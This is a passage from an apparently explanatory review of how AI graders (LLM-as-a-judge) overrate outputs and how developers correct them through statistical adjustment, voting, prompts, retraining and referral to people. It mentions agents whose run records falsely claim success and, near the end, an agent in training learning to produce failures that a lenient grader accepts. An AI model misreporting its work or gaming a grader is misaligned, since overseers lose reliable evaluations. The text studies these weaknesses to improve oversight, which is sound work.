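That assumption can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's when Mistral Large was the grader.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
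| Reported rates, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Basic formula, one shared set of labels | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Basic formula, separate labels for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying shared error rates to both models made the comparison much less accurate than the raw scores did. The estimated difference was −33.0 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, so the result looked conclusive. Using separate labels for each model avoided this false confidence, but the basic formula then gave an interval from −64 to +53. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but put the difference about ten points too high.

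Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with intervals, before sharing labels between models. A clear difference in J is a strong reason not to share labels, but the lack of a clear difference doesn't make sharing safe. In the mathematics results, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction wrongly made Gemma look clearly worse.

Old labels can also mislead prediction-powered inference, because the correction depends on how many of the labeled outputs were good. Suppose 50% of the old model's outputs were good and the lenient grader reported 85.5%. The correction would then subtract 35.5 points. For a new model with 92.5% good outputs, it would turn the reported 94.4% into 58.9%. The basic formula would still give 92.5% if the grader's error rates stayed the same. Lee and colleagues prefer the basic formula for this reason, though it doesn't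 work when one model's mistakes are harder to spot than another's.

### Mapping scores onto the human scale

When a grader gives scores instead of verdicts, the simplest correction is to subtract its signed bias from every score. More flexible methods fit a separate adjustment for each score level.

Isotonic regression corrects grader scores using a sample of outputs that people have also scored. It replaces each grader score with roughly the average human score for outputs at that level, adjusted so that a higher grader score never maps to a lower corrected score. If people gave an average of 4.2 to the outputs that the grader scored 5, every 5 becomes 4.2.

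Quantile matching replaces each grader score with the human score at the same percentile. If 30% of the grader's scores are 2 or lower and 30% of the human scores are 3 or lower, a 2 becomes a 3. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 correction methods using four graders and five sets of human ratings, and their version of quantile matching did best overall. Fourteen of the 17 methods brought scores significantly closer to the human scores, and correction narrowed the gap in error between small and large graders.

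Quantile matching has a drawback for lenient graders. All of a grader's scores are at or below its top score, so Subasic and colleagues' formula always maps the top score to the highest score that people used. If a grader gives most outputs a 5, and people gave at least one output a 5, all of those outputs keep their 5.

Isotonic regression can lower those scores, but it narrows their range. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it on three AI graders that were stricter than expert panels. It fitted a separate mapping for each grader on each of four qualities, using 300 panel scores of AI diagnoses and 30 of ward diagnoses. The mappings removed the average gap between the graders and the panels and brought the graders closer to one another. They also bunched the scores near the top, because every score rose but none could exceed 5. The method guarantees an average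 gap of zero on the data used to fit it, so the zero gap is not evidence that the corrected scores would be accurate on new diagnoses.

A developer also has to correct the quantity the decision depends on. Lyu and Thompson used a nine-point scale on which 7 or more meant a response was usable without edits. One grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses only 0.12 points too high on average, but it overstated the share of usable responses by 17.3 percentage points. Its scores were bunched near the pass mark, and subtracting 0.12 from each would have corrected their average but not their spread.

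### Single verdicts and rankings

Correcting an average doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In the original example, the lenient grader accepted 944 of 1,000 outputs, about 56 of them bad. Correcting the pass rate to 92.5% doesn't change which outputs the grader accepted, so a release gate that used the grader would still let those bad outputs through.

Mapped scores have the same weakness. Lyu and Thompson almost eliminated the average bias of their graders, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. Typical errors were therefore only about 4% smaller than if every response had received the average rating. Some of the remaining error comes from the workers' own ratings, because only one worker rated each response.

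Most mappings from raw to corrected scores can't fix a ranking either, because an output with a higher raw score than another never gets a lower corrected score. Correction can make two outputs tie but can't reverse their order. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction.

In Badawi and colleagues' mental-health study, for example, o4-mini gave nearly every reply a 5 for safety and ranked the models very differently from the experts. A mapping could lower those 5s to the experts' average without identifying any unsafe replies. Separate human labels for each model could correct the ranking, but the corrected ranking would come almost entirely from those labels.

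A correction that uses more than the grader's score can change the rankings. AI graders often favour long text, so *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) added response length to its mapping, and its rankings became more accurate. This only helps with a bias that the developer has identified and can measure.

### Renewing the labels

None of these studies tested how quickly a calibration set goes out of date, so there is no good basis for a fixed schedule such as once a quarter. Whether a developer needs new labels depends on what has changed:

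- A new grader, or a new grading prompt, usually needs no new human labels. The developer can run it on the outputs that people have already labelled, as Fiedler points out. The exception is a prompt that the developer tuned on those same labels.
- A new model needs its own labels for prediction-powered inference. For the basic formula or the regression method, it needs at least enough to check that the grader's error rates still hold. *Causal Judge Evaluation* likewise uses a small fresh sample to test whether an old mapping still fits.
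- A new kind of task, or a much harder set of prompts, calls for new labels under any method, because the grader's error rates may change even if the model doesn't.

A model in training is effectively a new model at each checkpoint, and its remaining errors may become harder to spot. Outside training, developers will still need to recheck fairly often. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chosen model or grader can become outdated within months.

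Arawjo recommends a minimum of 30 labels, which would take six hours for each new model at the 12 minutes per label that Peng and colleagues needed. Thirty labels are enough to reveal a large bias in the average score, but too few to show how often the grader accepts bad work. The 30 replies that Yu and colleagues checked were also too few to show this.

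## Changing the grader: voting, instructions, retraining and referral to people

To stop bad outputs from getting through, a developer has to change how the grader reaches its verdicts or have people decide some cases, because correcting a pass rate doesn't change any individual verdict. Making a grader stricter is easy, since one that rejects everything has a perfect TNR, but a change makes the grader better at separating good work from bad only if it raises the TNR by more than it lowers the TPR.

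### Voting

Jain and colleagues had their fourteen graders vote on whether comments giving programming feedback were valid, and accepted a comment if at least eight rated it valid. The majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, no better than a typical single grader. Voting removes mistakes that only a few graders make, but most of these graders accepted most of the invalid comments.

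They then failed a comment if at least four of the fourteen graders called it invalid. This veto raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 comments, of which 75 are invalid, as in the study.

| Rule | Invalid comments rejected (of 75) | Valid comments rejected (of 925) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of fourteen graders | 14 | not reported |
| Veto by any four | 23 | 42 |
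| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 40 | 150 |
| Veto by any one | about 55 | up to about 390 |

The last row is an estimate. The fourteen graders unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid comments, but some of the other comments may have missed unanimous acceptance only because a grader returned no usable verdict.

The veto by four has a Youden's J of 0.26, compared with 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which needs one model call instead of fourteen. Jain and colleagues chose four votes because that threshold gave the smallest error in the estimated share of valid comments. The 42 valid comments wrongly rejected nearly offset the 52 invalid ones wrongly accepted, so the reported pass rate is 93.5% when the true rate is 92.5%. This balance depends on the share of invalid comments. If half were invalid, the pass rate under the same rule would be 82%. A developer also needs human labels to find the right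 number of votes.

Voting also helped little in grading computer-use agents. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the top three graders was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single grader, at several times the cost. The top graders tended to misjudge the same hard runs, even when they came from different companies. At least one grader in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of runs, but a pool that mixes strict and lenient graders will often contain both verdicts, and voting gives no way to tell which is right.

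Shared errors also limited the benefit of combining three graders of South African hospital diagnoses. When Rouillard and colleagues averaged the graders' safety scores, the severe error rate was 4.2%, which was lower than the rates for Claude and Gemini but higher than the 3.2% for o3 alone. At least one grader made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and at least two of the three did so on five of those.

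Averaging graders' scores also averages their biases. In Keeman and Keeman's study of risky conversations, the plain average of the three graders overrated empathy by 0.21 points, because Claude's strictness only partly offset the leniency of the other two. Giving Claude 60% of the weight, GPT-5.4 Mini 25% and Gemini 15% reduced the bias to 0.01. Keeman and Keeman chose these weights after comparing the graders' scores with their psychologist's, so the near-zero bias relative to his ratings isn't evidence that the weights would work elsewhere.

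Having one grader mark the same work many times is no substitute for using a better grader. Ospanov and colleagues had four models mark each altered Olympiad proof 16 times and took the most frequent mark. With MathArena's grading prompt, this changed each model's bias by at most 0.09 points out of 7 compared with a single attempt. With prompts from two other projects, the change was as large as 0.52 points, but the three lenient models all remained more than a point too generous. Repetition mainly removes random variation, and most of this leniency was systematic.

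#### Unanimous juries for database queries

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested a stricter voting rule, under which a jury of AI models accepts a database query only if every member does. Six open models each wrote one query for each of 82 questions about an online shop, for a total of 492. Ullah and Serwadda ran every query on ten versions of the database and counted it as correct only if its results always matched those of a query written by a person. The same six models then graded the queries by reading them, alone and in every possible jury of two to six.

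The best single graders had a J just below 0.4. Some graders accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of two or three graders improved the best J only slightly. If two graders each accepted 60% of wrong queries and erred independently, both would accept only 36% of them, and J would rise to about 0.6. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that the graders shared many of their errors. Juries of four or five accepted fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones, so J hardly changed.

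The choice of members mattered as well as their number. Juries that included both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were often among the best, while Code Llama had a J of about zero on its own queries. Ullah and Serwadda sensibly advise developers to test a jury on queries from the model it will review. But their own results for individual models are rough, because five of the six models answered almost every question correctly and so produced very few wrong queries. If a model wrote only four wrong queries, one missed error would change the false positive rate by 25 percentage points.

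### Instructions

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, and it works best when the grader has something definite to compare the answer with. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, giving GPT-4 its own solution to each mathematics problem raised its TNR from 30% to 85%. The only extra work was solving each problem once. They did not measure how many correct answers GPT-4 then rejected.

The same help can backfire when a grader has to award partial credit. A reference solution and marking scheme made most of Ospanov and colleagues' graders more lenient, but removing them made several graders too harsh. Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem. When the final mark was the most frequent of 16, Kimi-K2.5's bias stayed between +2.15 and +2.34 points across the three projects' grading prompts, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed between +1.33 and +1.49.

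Warning graders about false claims of success is not enough either. Sun and colleagues' prompt told graders that an agent's record might falsely claim success and that they should judge from all the evidence. Even so, two thirds of the graders' errors were accepting incomplete tasks. The study had no run without the warning, so it's unclear how much the warning helped. Sun and colleagues suggest telling graders to explicitly verify that the task was completed, but they didn't test this.

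Another approach is to tell the grader to be tough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B rate the explanations that four models gave when classifying the sentiment of 400 texts. It used nine criteria, each with five levels. The original prompt already said that evaluations "should be very critical", but the ratings were generous, averaging close to 5 on several criteria. When Overton added three lines telling the grader to be "harsh but fair", average ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on which model had written the explanations.

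Most of the reductions were small, but GPT-OSS-120B lowered its own average for coherence from 4.86 to 3.63, which moved it from level with the other models to clearly last. A harsh prompt can therefore change models' rankings as well as their scores. Overton considers the wider spread of ratings an improvement, but without human ratings we can't tell whether the grader found real flaws or marked good explanations down. Wahi compared a code grader with reference scores and found that instructions meant to counter leniency brought no lasting gain in agreement.

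Prompting a grader to look for faults can make it too strict. In earlier comparisons, graders that had to find bugs often rejected a quarter or more of the correct programs.

Splitting criteria is a more targeted change. Mahmoud and colleagues traced 36% of the false credits in their training runs to criteria with several parts, where the grader gave full credit for a response that met only some of them. A developer can split a criterion that requires both a fact and its explanation into two, so that a response with only the fact gets half the credit instead of all of it. Splitting can also raise marks, because a strict grader would have given that response nothing under the original criterion. If a response has to meet every part to pass, wrong rejections add up across the parts. A grader that correctly accepts each part 96% of the time would accept both parts of a good response only 92%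 of the time, if its errors were independent. Grading each part separately also takes more model calls. Splitting plausibly helps, but the evidence for it is the kinds of errors graders make, not a measured rise in TNR.

Longer reasoning helps weak graders more than strong ones. Sun and colleagues tested each model with and without extended reasoning, or at two levels of it. With more reasoning, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.9 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. They report only accuracy, so these gains could come from catching more failures, rejecting fewer successes or both. More reasoning also makes each verdict more expensive, and the models that gain least are already the most expensive.

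### Retraining a grader for computer-use agents

Retraining can also raise a grader's TNR, at some cost in TPR. Sun and colleagues trained two graders, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, from open Qwen3.5 models. The process had four main steps:

1. Strong AI graders judged a large collection of agents' runs, with different selections of screenshots.
2. Sun and colleagues kept a run only if the graders agreed almost unanimously and none of the strongest dissented. About 85% of the runs passed.
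3. The Qwen models learned to imitate the graders' verdicts and written reasoning on nearly 100,000 examples from about 70,000 runs.
4. Reinforcement learning then gave them extra practice on about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that looked like successes. Sun and colleagues chose cases that the model got wrong in its standard answer but sometimes got right when it tried again.

The table shows each model before and after training, tested on the 1,019 runs that people had labelled and on the 284 hard ones.

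| Grader and test | TNR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, all runs | 59.9% → 86.0% | 98.9% → 86.6% |
| 9B, hard runs | 14.1% → 57.6% | 97.7% → 66.3% |
| 35B, all runs | 74.5% → 86.2% | 92.4% → 85.0% |
| 35B, hard runs | 36.9% → 60.1% | 83.7% → 68.6% |

Training raised the 9B model's TNR by 26 points and lowered its TPR by 12 points. On the full set, its grades would have given a success rate of about 66% before training and about 45% afterwards, close to the true 43%. The improvement is much smaller on hard runs, where J rose from 0.12 to 0.24. On those runs, the trained model's grades would still give a success rate of about 50% when the true rate is 30%.

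Much of the change in the 35B model is that it became stricter. On the full set, its TNR rose by 11.7 points and its TPR fell by 7.4, so J improved by only 0.04. Sun and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning stage mainly reduced wrong acceptances while increasing wrong rejections, without making the grader much better at telling success from failure. This can be worthwhile when wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections, but it also means discarding more good runs.

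The labels limit what this method can teach. No person labelled the training runs, so when all the strong graders made the same mistake, the filter kept the wrong label as correct. The filter also removed many ambiguous runs, which are the ones a grader most needs help with.

The trained graders cost little to run. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run for an agent needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 and about $68 from OS-Shepherd-9B, not counting the cost of training the grader. The trained graders also caught more failures than other open Qwen models did on two existing sets of computer and phone tasks. Their verdicts were checked against each task's own checking program, which can also be wrong.

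#### Overcorrection in a mental-health grader

Retraining can make a grader reject good work, as Keeman and Keeman found. They trained an open Google model to imitate a weighted mix of three AI graders' scores. Bad replies were rare, so they initially included each one three times in the training data. Most of these replies gave unsafe advice or encouraged dependence on the chatbot, and the model learned to score replies too low on both counts. The intraclass correlation between its scores for advice and the target scores fell from 0.36 to 0.14. Keeman and Keeman then repeated only the rarer kinds of bad reply, and the correlation rose to 0.33.

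The final version caught 49% of the replies that the target scores counted as failures, up from 22% before training. Both figures include replies used for training, so they probably overstate how well the grader would do on new conversations. The target scores also reflect the errors of the AI graders they were based on. When a user was holding blades, the psychologist gave the chatbot's reply 0 for empathy, but even the best of the three AI graders gave it 4. Reweighting scores like these could not have taught the new grader to give a 0.

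### Fine-tuning and bandit grading for proofs

Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models as graders, using proofs with planted errors. They set a target mark for each part of a proof in advance, then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a correct proof, the marking scheme and the target marks, and had it introduce errors that should lose the right number of points. Claude then criticised and revised its own work for up to five rounds. When experts checked 50 of these proofs, 83% of the intended marks were within one point of the experts' marks.

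They also developed a method that leaves the model unchanged. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible mark from 0 to 7 is one machine, or "arm". The model first writes a justification for every mark. It then judges how fair a justification is on a scale from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a reward between 0 and 1. In each round after every mark has had one turn, the program tests the mark with the highest value of

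average reward + *c* × √(2 ln *t* / *N*),

where *t* is the round, *N* is how often the program has already tested that mark, and *c* is 0.25. The second term gives neglected marks another chance. In round 16, it adds 0.59 for a mark tested once and 0.29 for one tested four times. The method needs eight justifications and 16 judgments per proof, or about 24 model calls.

The table shows signed bias on the 7-point scale and agreement with the reference marks, measured by weighted kappa. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76.

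| Grader | Change | Bias | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Fine-tuning | +3.23 → +0.27 | 0.02 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Fine-tuning | +1.54 → +0.77 | 0.36 → 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Bandit | +2.15 → +0.20 | 0.28 → 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Bandit | +1.38 → +0.34 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Bandit | +1.81 → −0.98 | 0.30 → 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Bandit | −0.62 → −0.60 | 0.64 → 0.66 |

For the bandit rows, the starting point is the most frequent of 16 marks. The fine-tuned models answered without extended reasoning, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others. Neither method has a TNR or TPR because Ospanov and colleagues report marks instead of accept-or-reject verdicts.

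A grader can have a bias near zero and still be inaccurate. The bandit method almost removed Kimi-K2.5's lenient bias because marks that were too low now offset those that were too high, but its typical error fell only from 3.05 points out of 7 to 2.65. Qwen3.5-27B went from clearly lenient to clearly strict, but its typical error fell more, from 3.04 points to 2.15. A developer who looked only at bias would prefer the result for Kimi-K2.5, although Qwen3.5-27B's marks were closer to the experts'.

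Fine-tuning had the same limitation when the graders received no reference solution or marking scheme. It moved Qwen3.5-27B's bias from −3.40 to +0.21, but kappa reached only 0.06. A grader that gave every proof the average mark would have no bias and a kappa of 0, so this model had learned roughly how high to mark but had barely learned to tell proofs apart. The fine-tuning data also included proofs of problems from the USAMO 2025, the competition the human-made test set is based on, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar problems. The bandit method can't help without a reference solution, because the model needs one to judge the justifications.

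### Referral to people

A developer can also let the grader decide only the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a way to do this with a guaranteed rate of agreement. The developer first needs a confidence score for each verdict. To get one, they prompt the grader to predict how several different people would judge the same case, and use the share of predictions that agree. The rest of the method works like this:

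1. People label a calibration set, and the grader judges the same cases.
2. The developer sets a high confidence threshold and counts how often the grader disagrees with people above it.
3. If the count is low enough to rule out an unacceptable disagreement rate, the developer lowers the threshold and tests again. The process stops at the first failure, and the developer uses the last threshold that passed.
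4. The grader decides new cases above the threshold. Cases below it go to a stronger grader with its own threshold, and then to people if that grader isn't confident either.

Suppose the developer wants at least 90% agreement and finds 20 disagreements in 300 confident verdicts. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, 20 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 3% of the time, so the threshold passes at the usual 95% level of certainty. The guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the calibration set.

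Agreement hides leniency just as accuracy does. The lenient grader from the earlier examples (TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25) agrees with experts 90.7% of the time when 92.5% of outputs are good. With a large enough calibration set, it could meet a guarantee of 90% agreement without referring any cases to people, yet it would still accept three quarters of the bad outputs. It is safer to limit the share of bad outputs that pass. To show with 95% certainty that this share is below 10%, a developer needs a calibration set with at least 29 bad outputs, and the grader must reject all of them. If 7.5% of outputs are bad, finding 29 requires labelling about 390 randomly chosen outputs.

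Referral also depends on the grader being less confident when it is wrong. The two graders of German medical answers that agreed best with physicians never abstained, so referring abstentions to people would have sent them no cases from these graders. A developer can also estimate uncertainty by grading the same answer several times or checking whether different graders disagree. But if a grader is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts, no confidence threshold can separate the two, and the developer has to refer nearly everything or accept a weaker guarantee.

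Jain and colleagues' fourteen graders show what referral based on disagreement might achieve. Suppose people reviewed every comment that the graders didn't unanimously accept, and always judged it correctly. Out of 1,000 comments, people would review up to about 440, and about 20 of the 75 invalid ones would still pass because every grader had accepted them. The TNR would be about 74%, with no loss of TPR. The review would take about 17 hours at the speed of Jain and colleagues' own labelling, which was about 2.4 minutes a comment.

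People don't always agree on the hard cases either. Sun and colleagues' annotators disagreed on a quarter of the 1,128 computer-use runs they labelled, and senior reviewers had to settle the verdict or discard the run. Sending hard cases to one tired reviewer would lose some of the benefit of human review.

Rouillard and colleagues come closest to a practical test of referral. They had AI models diagnose hospital patients and AI graders score the results, using the treating doctors' diagnoses as the reference. When every AI model scored poorly on a case, either the models or the doctors might be wrong, so they sent such cases to specialist panels. These made up 54% of the 300 cases the panels reviewed. The panels disagreed with the treating doctors on 137 of the 300, and more often when the AI safety scores were low. Low scores were therefore useful for deciding which cases specialists should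 see first. But the study used them to find possible errors by doctors, not bad outputs that a grader had wrongly accepted.

### Tests in training and at release gates

Almost all of these results come from fixed test sets, including those for the minority veto, the unanimous juries, the harsh prompt, bandit grading and every retrained grader. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OS-Shepherd itself, but they do not report training any agent on its verdicts. Jung and colleagues also tested referral on fixed sets of comparisons.

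Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger grader also worked during training in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, as did adding a style check to the Gaia2 grader. Wahi tried changing a grader's instructions alongside a working update system, but the agreement figures come from a fixed collection of code.

A fix that works on a set of existing runs could fail when the grader is used in training. OS-Shepherd-9B still accepts 42% of the hard failed runs. If an agent learned to produce failures like those, the grader's TNR would fall from 86% towards 58%. To check, researchers would have to train the same agent twice, once with the original grader and once with the retrained one, and have people label some of the accepted runs during training. At the pace of Sun and colleagues' annotators, labelling 100 runs at each of five checkpoints for both agents would take about 800 person-hours.
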